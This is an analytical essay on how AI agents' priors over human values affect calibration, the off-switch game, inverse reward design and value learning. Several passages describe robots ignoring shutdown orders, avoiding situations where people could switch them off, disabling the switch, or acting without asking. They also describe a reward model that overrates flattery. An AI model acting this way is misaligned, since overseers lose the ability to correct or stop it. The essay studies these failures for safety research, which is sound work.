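The forecaster can actually be calibrated if the data come from an objective distribution that his model includes and his prior doesn't exclude. Dawid shows that, under mild technical conditions, the forecasts then approach the objective probabilities. Dawid's result therefore supports Demski on both points, because without assumptions about the world it guarantees something only about the forecaster's beliefs, and extending the guarantee to the world requires realizability.

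Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated whatever happens, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. For example, if it always rains when the forecast chance of rain is 50% or less and never rains when it is higher, any forecaster will be badly miscalibrated on at least one of those two groups of days.

Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its makers use it tentatively and change it when its predictions fail. The same is true of an engineered prior, as long as its designer is watching the results. The designer can conclude that the distribution is wrong, even though the agent's own distribution gives the agent no reason to do so. Dawid warned that the replacement might not be better.

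### Can feedback repair the prior?

A defender of the Bayesian rule could accept all this and reply that a wrong prior is only a temporary problem, because the designer or the agent will learn from experience what to change. To learn this, they need to find out what the options were really worth.

The estimates alone may not be enough to determine the correction. In the example above, their variance of 1.25 is the sum of 0.25 from the true values and 1 from the errors. If the agent knows neither part, the same 1.25 could come from true values with variance 1 and errors with variance 0.25, and then an estimate of 3 should become 2.4 instead of 0.6. The clinic could separate the two parts by asking women the same question twice. Repeated measurement doesn't help when the error is the same each time, as when a reward model consistently overrates flattery.

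Smith and Winkler note that the true value of a chosen option is typically never revealed. A firm sees one outcome, which depends partly on luck, but it can measure that outcome in money. The assistant that empties the attic sees only the result and perhaps the owner's reaction. To infer her utility from that reaction, it must rely on its likelihoods, which may also be wrong.

Without feedback, forecasters mostly lose even their own confidence that they are calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider a forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes and thinks the order of the events makes no difference. She expects to be calibrated only if she also regards the events as independent. An agent's judgements about one utility function are rarely independent. Suppose the assistant makes a thousand forecasts that the owner will welcome some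 clearing-out, each with probability 0.6, and all of them depend on whether the owner wants the space. It expects the forecasts to be all right or all wrong, so it never expects the roughly six hundred correct forecasts that calibration requires.

Feedback is also scarcest for extreme options. In the example, about one option in 270 has an estimate above 3 and about one in 260,000 has an estimate above 5, so if the agent learns the true values of a thousand random options, about four will have estimates above 3 and almost certainly none will be above 5. But an agent that searches through a million options will typically pick one with an estimate of about 5.4. Demski points out more generally that learning methods can guarantee calibration only eventually, so extreme values the agent has rarely met remain a concern. The *AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions usually lie outside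 the region where designers have much data.

If every distribution is normal, the agent can learn the factor of 0.4 from ordinary options and apply it to extreme ones. Under other assumptions about the tails, extreme estimates may need less correction than this, or more. Mudd and colleagues' method allows for occasional very large true effects. With its two variance parameters set to 1, it lowers an estimate of 3 by about 0.86 and an estimate of 10 by only 0.38. The *AISC team report* tried a model in which some actions have much larger errors than others. A very high estimate then most likely belongs to one of the high-error actions, and the expected true value falls back towards the prior mean as the estimate rises. Results for middling options provide little evidence about which of these models is right for an estimate of 10.

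In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how far good results on past data can mislead. They simulated the placing of refugees in cities so that no method of assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method, which fitted a model to past placements and used it both to choose new ones and to evaluate them, reported gains of around 60%. They also prove that false gains can arise even when a model is accurate and calibrated on held-out data. Statistical models often pull their estimates towards zero where data are sparse, and the resulting errors may be small across past placements but large across the placements an optimiser selects. These results don't prove that real refugee programmes have no benefit, and a team that designed one of them has since developed estimates that don't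 rely on such a model.

Feedback is more useful if the agent collects it on the options it is about to choose. Suppose the agent picks an option using one set of estimates and then gets a second, independent estimate of that option. If the second estimate is unbiased, it will be right on average without any prior, because its errors didn't affect the selection. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay likewise suggested scrutinizing the best-looking options most. But the two estimates must not share a bias, and Bastani and colleagues found that training separate models on separate halves of the data doesn't ensure this. The agent must also be able to check the option before committing to it, which is hardest for plans unlike anything people have tried.

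## The off-switch game, where the human's utility is drawn from the robot's belief

An agent that is unsure what someone wants can often describe its plan to her and let her veto it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would choose to do this. They were responding to the worry that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

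In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action that gives a human utility $U$, and switching the robot off gives her 0. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximize her utility. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a later example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking outright has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and her average utility from the booking is then 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

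A rational human approves exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Write $G$ for the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0, and $L$ for the average size of the losses, with every positive value of $U$ counted as 0. Acting at once is worth $G-L$ and waiting is worth $G$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

$$\Delta = G-\max(G-L,\,0)=\min(G,\,L).$$

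For the hotel, $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so Rob gains 8 by asking. The paper's main theorem is that neither number can be negative, and that both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm. The theorem depends on the human choosing according to $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's best alternative.

### What the theorem needs from the prior

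Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that $U$ is "assumed to be sampled from a prior", and that "for now" the robot's initial belief is that same distribution. This looks like Demski's first condition, that the true utility function really is a draw from the agent's prior, but the proof doesn't need it. If $U$ is 25, waiting and booking outright both give Alice 25. If $U$ is −25, waiting gives her 0 and booking gives her −25. Whatever $U$ is, no other choice does better than waiting, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how often each value occurs, or on whether there is a population in which it occurs.

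Suppose Rob mistakenly believes that Alice's utility is spread evenly from −10 to 90. It expects 40 from booking outright and 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 from asking, so it still asks. If Alice is actually drawn from a population with utilities spread evenly from −40 to 60, Rob gets 18 on average, the same as a robot with the correct belief, even though its prior overestimates the average customer's utility by 30.

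The theorem requires the prior to give some probability to the action being harmful. If Rob believes the booking's utility is between 0 and 100, it expects 50 whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by asking before it books. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, since the prior needn't include the true distribution or anything close to it, but a programmer can still fail to meet it.

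Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which an action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preference. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 54 instead of −50, so it regards the action as good whatever she prefers. If she orders it to shut down, it concludes that she made a mistake and carries on. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot does this when the action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average and makes the average negative whatever strategy the human follows. Carey adds that an erroneous prior can cause the same failure. Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order raises the best average in the example to 0.9, though a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid situations in which people can give the order.

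### Why the human is "sampled" at all

The sampling comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to analyse games whose players don't know one another's payoffs, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on its beliefs about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that gives each player a type, which fixes the player's payoffs and information. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, but each sees only their own type. In the off-switch game, the human's type is $U$.

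The lottery doesn't have to take place. Harsanyi writes of players drawn from "hypothetical populations", although he also suggests that the lottery can represent the real social process that produced the players, as it would look to an observer who knew only what they all know. He says the difference between subjective probabilities and known frequencies is "immaterial" to how a Bayesian player decides, because the player would use either in the same way if the numbers were the same. He is right about the decision, but its results depend on what Alice actually wants.

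In economics, the common prior assumption is that all the players' beliefs come from a single distribution, which each player has updated on different information. If several players are uncertain about each other, this assumption rules out some combinations of beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi calls a game consistent if such a distribution exists, and shows that the distribution is then essentially unique.

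In the off-switch game, only the robot is uncertain, so a theorist can take whatever the robot believes and treat it as the distribution from which the human's utility is drawn. A theorist who sets the belief equal to the prior in this way is claiming nothing about people like Alice.

The assumption needs a defence when there are more players. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. (Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.) Suppose Alice's friend puts the chance that Alice would like the hotel at 60%, and Rob's designer puts it at 90%. If both figures are common knowledge, the two must have started from different priors.

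Aumann thought this shouldn't happen to rational people. He later wrote that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only", in a passage that *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes as typical. This view makes the common prior an objective Bayesian one.

Morris (1995) asks in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are, when Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person. The contrast is sharp when the probabilities are about somebody's utilities. Under a common prior, Alice may like or dislike the hotel, but her friend and the designer must make the same guess about her preference unless one of them has learned something the other hasn't.

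Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects to interpreting the prior as what players believed before they learned anything. He calls this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian" and finds the common prior assumption problematic under it. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, judges Aumann's defence purely formal. These objections do not affect the off-switch theorem, which holds whoever's prior is used, but they count against a designer's claim that Rob's prior must be right because every reasonable person would share it.

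### When asking has a cost

The theorem assumes that asking the human does not itself reduce utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the game's main results need this assumption.

Suppose each question reduces utility by 1, perhaps because it interrupts Alice. Rob believes her utility is between −10 and 90, so it now expects 39.5 from asking and 40 from booking outright, and it books. If the true range is −40 to 60, booking yields 10 on average and asking would have yielded 17, so the mistaken prior now loses an average of 7 units of utility per customer.

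Rob asks only if it expects the question to prevent losses of more than 1 on average. For a range 100 units wide that starts at $-b$, with $b$ less than 50, the average loss is

$$L=\frac{b}{100}\times\frac b2=\frac{b^2}{200}.$$

This is more than 1 only when $b$ is above about 14.1. A robot that believes the range is −20 to 80 is also wrong, but it asks and gets the full 17. So the prior has to be accurate enough to put $L$ on the correct side of the cost.

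The 17 and the 10 are averages over customers, so they hold only if the customers' utilities really are "sampled from a prior". Near the end of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case in which this could be true. A designer sells robots to customers whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which she knows from market research. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of their own utility. The researchers then drop the assumption that the robot's belief is correct and vary how uncertain the robot is.

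Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots produce the most value when the spread of their belief equals the spread of the true posterior. A more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to wait for the human's decision, but it becomes less useful once its uncertainty exceeds that of the true posterior. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a veto stops a bad proposal without supplying a good one. For example, suppose Rob the robot can propose one of two hotels to Alice, who values one at 30 and would reject the other. If Rob follows a hint that is right nine times out of ten, Alice gets 27 on average. If Rob is so unsure of her preferences that it treats the hint as noise, it picks at random and she gets 15 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will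 be ineffective.

The designer in this case is in the same position as the clinic, with market research in place of interviews.

### Learning and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a general result about the value of information, which Neth attributes to I. J. Good (1967). Suppose an agent with probabilities $p$ can find out which one of several possible observations $E$ is true before it chooses an act $f$. Good proved that

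$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb E_{p(\cdot\mid E)}[f]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb E_p[f].$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing now. An agent that learns first can always ignore the observation and make the same choice it would have made without it, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better if some observation would change its choice.

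Both sides of the inequality use the agent's own probabilities, so it guarantees only that the agent won't expect to lose by learning. The agent may still lose. In the attic example, the assistant overestimated how much the owner's remark about the mess would reveal, so it expected to gain by listening but did worse on average.

Neth points out that deferring differs from learning, because an agent that only learns can still choose any of its original acts, while one that defers has to accept the human's decision. This makes no difference in the original game, where a robot that knew whether $U$ was positive would make the same choice as the human, but it does matter if her decision might be wrong.

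### When the answer may be wrong

Alice might say no to a hotel that she would enjoy, because she is fooling herself or has some strategic reason, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ her answer is the opposite of what she prefers. Asking is then worth $(1-\varepsilon)G-\varepsilon L$ and booking outright is still worth $G-L$. If Rob expects the booking to be good on average, it does better to defer only when

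$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With the range −10 to 90, $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so Rob stops deferring once the error rate passes about 1.2%, as Neth found. At a 2% error rate, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Rob could also listen to her answer and then decide for itself. That is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book even if she said no, treating her refusal as only weak evidence against the hotel.

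With the range −40 to 60, deferring beats booking on average if the human's error rate is below 8/26, or about 31%. If this is the true range and the error rate is 2%, deferring would give about 17.5 on average, but a robot that believes in the higher range books and gets an average of 10. Because the human can err, deferring is no longer best for every value of $U$, so Rob's choice depends on its prior. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot won't defer.

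Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead. If the robot's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if she overruled it at random. The first is larger the more her approval responds to $U$ and the less certain the robot is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

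A robot can be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to give the child a large red off switch. Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior may be right to overrule people, but points out that one with a strange prior would overrule them by the same reasoning. Designers therefore have to write down the right prior. Neth thinks this is presumably just as hard as writing down the right reward function, which the game was supposed to spare them.

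For the hotel, that seems too pessimistic. At an error rate of 2%, Rob defers for any 100-unit range that starts between about −87 and −13, so a designer could misjudge the range badly and still get the right behaviour. But $G$ and $L$ are much harder to compare in an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. No market research covers such a plan, and a robot that went ahead by mistake couldn't reverse it the way it could cancel a hotel booking.

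### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning is free, and that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that advanced AI systems will meet all these conditions. Exact updating can be computationally infeasible, and any physical system has reason to give some probability to its own malfunction. In other work, he shows that an agent that is unsure it will update by Bayes' rule can rationally refuse free information. Agents that represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities may refuse it too.

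So may agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may. One such rule starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a hotel is worth 10 or −10 to Alice, with even odds. Rob can read a free review that recommends the hotel with probability 0.5 if she would love it and 0.1 if she would hate it. Without the review, Rob doesn't book, and gets 0. With a recommendation, it would book. Seen in advance, reading the review leads to −10 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.70 and 10 with probability 0.25. By this rule, that is worth

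$$-10+0.95^2\times10+0.25^2\times10=-0.35,$$

so Rob refuses to read the review, although reading it has an expected utility of 2.

The misleading recommendations are what deter Rob. The original game has none, and Alice's decision takes effect whatever Rob thinks of it. Waiting is then at least as good as acting for every value of $U$, so even a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes would wait. This objection therefore matters mainly in combination with the previous one, or when the robot has to process the answer itself and might do so badly.

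Neth sees a dilemma in that assumptions strong enough to prove an agent will defer may not hold for real systems, while assumptions weak enough to cover most systems don't prove much. The game is also very short, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. Whether a robot would still defer once it had all the evidence is a separate question.

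### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Alice knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her, but people who supervise a capable machine will often know less than it does about what it is proposing. Garber and colleagues study this with a game in which a human wants files deleted. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

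| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. It is therefore best for the assistant to bypass the human half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

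The argument that waiting is best for every value fails here because the human doesn't know what she is approving. The prior therefore matters even though asking is free and her answers are honest. Suppose the true probability of version 1.0 were 0.1, not 0.5. Running legacy code would then yield 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant should switch itself off when it sees it. If the assistant still believed the probability was 0.5, it would run the code.

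Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, making the human better informed can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks every time if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant asks about only one of two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

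If the assistant can tell the human which code it has, it can always defer, and the average in the first game rises to 2. But when it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can make it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring. More information or communication never lowers the average that two perfectly coordinated players can achieve, so in these examples the assistant defers less because that serves the human better.

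All of these results assume that the human and the assistant know the same prior, which is a substantive assumption here, unlike in the hotel example. Suppose the assistant thinks that versions 1.0 and 2.0 are equally likely whichever code it sees. The human thinks that the code is legacy with probability 0.9 if she is running version 1.0, and with probability 0.1 if she is running 2.0. She therefore believes that the code and the version are strongly related, while the assistant believes they are unrelated. Each set of beliefs is coherent, but no single lottery could produce both, so they have no shared average for deciding when the assistant should ask.

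## Uniform and simplicity priors as the rationally required starting point

Suppose the human and the assistant who disagreed about how the code relates to the operating system had the same information. An objective Bayesian would say that at least one of them had the wrong prior, even though both were coherent.

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) made this a basic requirement of consistency. He granted that a prior not based on frequencies is subjective in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge and no experiment could measure it. But he called it objective because it doesn't depend on the personality of whoever uses it.

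A prior of this kind over utility functions would address Demski's doubt that people have precise beliefs, because an objective Bayesian would calculate the probabilities instead of trying to find them in a designer's mind. It would also settle the dispute between the two designers who imagined populations of humanities at 60% and 90%, since people with the same information would have to use the same figure. The case for maximising expected utility would then resemble the one Demski accepts for precise subjective beliefs, except that it would use the beliefs a designer ought to have instead of the ones she has. Maximising expected utility still wouldn't guarantee good results on average.

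### Spreading belief as evenly as the information allows

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference to cases where the agent knows a little. The entropy of a distribution is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The rule is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the information.

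Suppose that throwing out an owner's papers lowers her utility by 0, 10 or 20 units, and a designer knows only that the average loss to earlier owners was 5. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would fit that average, as would 0.75, 0 and 0.25, but each set rules out a loss that the designer has no reason to rule out. Of all the distributions that fit, the one with the highest entropy has probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

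Jaynes connected this to frequencies by proving that, among all the long series of owners whose costs average 5, the overwhelming majority have roughly these proportions. That supports a prediction only if the designer knows every constraint that affects the proportions. If many owners have already moved their most valuable papers out of the attic, the real proportions will differ. Jaynes thought such failures could be instructive. Around 1900, physicists got the wrong heat capacities from what was in effect a maximum-entropy calculation, which was an early clue that energy comes in discrete levels. They could detect the error because they could measure heat capacities, but nobody can measure humanity's true utility function in the same way.

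The philosopher Jon Williamson has long defended a version of this view. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) requires beliefs to be probabilities, to match the evidence about physical probabilities, and otherwise to "equivocate sufficiently between the basic propositions that we can express". Williamson doesn't claim that evidence alone justifies equivocating. A Mathematical Association of America review of his 2010 book quotes him as saying that where probabilities are fully determined, "they are determined by more than evidence alone".

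His main argument is an appeal to caution. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit both flu and meningitis, and the doctor doesn't know which is more common. She will ignore meningitis if she gives it a probability of zero, but not if she divides her belief between the two. This is a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but equal probabilities don't always lead to cautious acts. If the owner who treasures her papers would lose 8 units instead of 20, an assistant that started from 0.5 would expect a gain of 5 − 4 = 1 unit from emptying the attic, and would throw out her papers without knowing anything about her.

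### How many possibilities are there?

With the original payoffs and two candidates at 0.5 each, emptying the attic has an expected utility of −5. But suppose the designer lists three separate reasons an owner might want the space, for a guest room, a workshop or ski storage. Now three of the four possibilities favour emptying the attic. Under indifference, those three have a total probability of 0.75, so the expected utility is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 and the assistant empties the attic.

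Williamson accepts that the answer depends on the agent's language. He argues that it should, because a language already contains information about the world. For example, people with dozens of words for snow probably live somewhere snowy. This seems reasonable for ordinary words about values, since people tend to name what matters to them. It is less convincing for a list of features in a program, which may include whatever the sensors happened to measure.

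Objective Bayesians also disagree about what to spread evenly. Suppose the evidence shows only that the physical chance of the owner wanting the space is between 0.6 and 1. Williamson's rule gives 0.6, the least committal figure in the range. Masterton, a critic, would spread belief evenly over the possible chances, which gives 0.8. The assistant would empty the attic at 0.8 but not at 0.6. *Invariant Equivocation*, which tries to connect the two approaches, describes objective Bayesianism as a minority view with a few dedicated advocates.

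### One unit of safety for r units of speed

Suppose that one unit of safety is worth $r$ units of speed to the owner of a driverless car, and the designer knows only that $r$ is between 1 and 100. She could put a uniform prior on $r$, on $1/r$ (the safety that one unit of speed is worth), or on the logarithm of $r$.

| Uniform prior on | Probability that r exceeds 10 | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| r | 90/99, or 91% | 50.5 |
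| 1/r | 0.09/0.99, or 9% | 4.7 |
| log r | 1/2, or 50% | 21.5 |

If the car can gain one unit of safety by giving up 10 units of speed, the exchange is worth $r-10$ in units of speed. A car with the uniform prior on $1/r$ refuses it, and a car with either of the other priors accepts. (Counted in units of safety, the prior on $\log r$ would also favour refusing, because the candidate utility functions have no common scale.)

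Jaynes's way of choosing was to ask which changes would leave the problem the same. He imagined two observers who want to estimate how often some random event occurs, and who know nothing about the time scale. Their watches run at different speeds, so one observer's rate is always $q$ times the other's. They have the same information, so they must use the same density $f$. They are also describing the same process, so their priors must agree about it. Together these requirements give

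$$f(\lambda)=q\,f(q\lambda)\quad\text{for every } q>0,$$

and the only solutions are proportional to $1/\lambda$, which is the uniform prior on $\log\lambda$.

The same argument works for $r$. If one designer measures speed in miles per hour and another in kilometres per hour, their values of $r$ differ by a constant factor, and designers who know nothing about the scale should have priors that keep the same form after the conversion. The uniform prior on $\log r$ stays uniform under this conversion and when $r$ is replaced with $1/r$. So invariance selects the 50% answer for a single exchange rate between arbitrarily chosen units.

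But the designer did know something about the scale, because she knew that $r$ was between 1 and 100. She needs some limits, since the total of $1/r$ over all positive numbers is infinite. Jaynes thought the prior should still be proportional to $1/r$ within whatever range expresses a person's ignorance. His argument doesn't determine that range, though, and the result depends heavily on it. With an upper limit of 10,000, the probability that $r$ exceeds 10 rises to 75%, and with an upper limit of 20 it falls to 23%.

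Jeffreys, whose work on priors Jaynes built on, found a more general rule that gives equivalent priors whichever parameter one starts from. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well an observation can distinguish nearby values of the parameter. The prior therefore depends on what the agent will observe. If owners report $r$ with errors whose typical size doesn't depend on $r$, the rule gives the uniform prior on $r$. If the typical error is a constant percentage of $r$, it gives the uniform prior on $\log r$. If owners report $1/r$ with errors of constant typical size, it gives the uniform prior on $1/r$. So before any owner has answered, the designer's probability that $r$ exceeds 10 could be 91%, 50% or 9%, depending on how she plans to ask.

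Invariance arguments help less when the uncertainty isn't about a scale. Jaynes notes that if a problem has too few symmetries for its unknowns, they determine the prior only partly. The two candidates here, an owner who wants the space and one who treasures her papers, aren't related by a change of units. Swapping their labels would justify a probability of 0.5 for each only if the designer knew nothing that distinguished them, but she knows a good deal about attics and old letters. Symmetry also can't determine whether extra safety matters less once a car is fairly safe, or whether privacy belongs on the list of values. In a later chapter, *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), Jaynes called the problem of turning information into a unique prior "the as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

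### The prior in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a method that needs a prior over values. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward function she writes doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes this function literally may drive through lava. In inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the function as evidence about what she wants.

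A reward function here consists of weights $w$, one for each feature of the terrain. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the engineer wrote, and let $\tilde\phi$ list how much of each feature the robot encounters, on average, when it follows them in the training environment. The robot assumes that she probably wrote something that works well there, so its posterior is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

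The number $\beta$ says how good she is at writing reward functions, and $Z(w)$ allows for everything else she might have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava weight affects neither $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ nor $Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight is the same after training as before.

The paper doesn't state which prior the experiments used. One of its two approximate formulas for the posterior simply leaves out $P(w)$, which amounts to a flat prior on the weights. (In the simpler experiments, the researchers did choose a reward function uniformly at random, but it was the one the engineer wrote, not the true one.)

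A flat prior on the weights favors one side of the dispute about $r$. Suppose the weights on safety and speed are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and $r$ is the safety weight divided by the speed weight. Given that $r$ is between 1 and 100, the probability that it exceeds 10 is 9%, the same as with the uniform prior on $1/r$. So a designer who leaves out the prior to avoid making assumptions has still assumed that a unit of safety is probably worth less than ten units of speed.

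If the prior on the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that averaging discards the uncertainty, since it is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function. They had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of weights, and it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This success came from combining a prior with a cautious decision rule, so it doesn't support maximising expected reward under that prior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses a similar model of the engineer but does maximise expected reward, so the mean of the prior determines how the robot treats anything absent from training.

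The choice of features also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to perform well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. If the program described terrain by red, green and blue values, probably no set of weights on those values would represent what the engineer wants.

Other researchers leave the prior more open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only a prior over true reward functions and a way to approximately compute the posterior. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward function as a random variable because the agent doesn't know it. An objective Bayesian would accept that step if the agent's information determined a distribution, but the robot's information about lava doesn't determine one.

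### Simplicity priors

Indifference fails if the list of candidate utility functions is infinite, because equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity. A simplicity prior avoids this by treating each candidate as a computer program and giving a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs get more weight. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on this idea in the 1960s, and its supporters see it as a precise form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

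The length of a description depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language, a reward function that penalises lava takes 20 more bits than one that ignores it. The prior odds are then $2^{20}$, or about a million to one, in favour of ignoring lava. In another language, which has a short built-in term for ground that destroys robots, the two functions might be equally long and the odds even. In general, if a change of language lengthens one description by $c$ bits relative to another, it changes their prior odds by a factor of $2^c$.

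$c$ can be no larger than the length of an interpreter, because adding one to a program written in one language lets it run in another. But that limit is far above 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text, since interpreters for everyday programming languages run to many thousands of characters.

Evidence usually makes up for this. Suppose the engineer is four times as likely to steer around lava if she wants to avoid it. Seeing her do so ten times multiplies the robot's odds that she wants to avoid it by $4^{10}$, which cancels the million. The advantage a language gives one hypothesis stays fixed as evidence accumulates. Two weather forecasters who start from different languages will therefore end up with much the same forecasts, as long as their hypotheses keep predicting different weather.

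The two reward functions fit the training map equally well, so a thousand more maps without lava would leave the odds at a million to one. This problem often arises when inferring values. Some utility functions predict the same behaviour in every situation, and many others differ only in situations that nobody has faced, where a powerful agent's choices may matter most. A forecaster with a badly chosen language makes some wrong forecasts and then recovers. But the robot might first discover its mistake by driving into the lava, and an agent that acts for humanity might never discover its mistake, because seeing what happened doesn't reveal how good it was.

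A designer could choose a language in which the things people care about have short descriptions. That might well produce a better prior, but her choice would depend on what she already believes about human values, and a designer with different beliefs could choose another language.

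## Inferring values from behaviour, and what counts as evidence

A program that computes utilities only assigns numbers to outcomes, so observations can't contradict it as they can a weather forecast. An agent with only a prior over such programs could therefore watch people indefinitely without changing its probabilities. To learn, it also needs likelihoods, which somebody has to supply by assuming how people's values affect what the agent sees.

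A survey could correct the assistant's mistaken likelihood for the remark about the mess only if somebody already knew which owners treasure their papers. The clinic also relied on a likelihood, because it assumed that a woman's answers reflect her utilities plus some noise.

### Choices as evidence

Inferring what people want from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), Ramachandran and Amir turned this into Bayesian inference by assuming that the person is "Boltzmann-rational". In situation $s$, someone with reward function $R$ chooses act $a$ with probability

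$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}} .$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she does $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better act. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this as the standard likelihood.

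Suppose the owner of the attic finds a box of letters and keeps it. Keeping it is worth 1 more to her than throwing it out if she treasures her papers, and 1 less if she wants the space. The likelihood ratio is then $e^\beta$. An assistant that started with a probability of 0.4 that she treasures her papers moves to 0.64 if it assumes $\beta$ is 1, and to 0.93 if it assumes $\beta$ is 3. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random and the assistant learns nothing.

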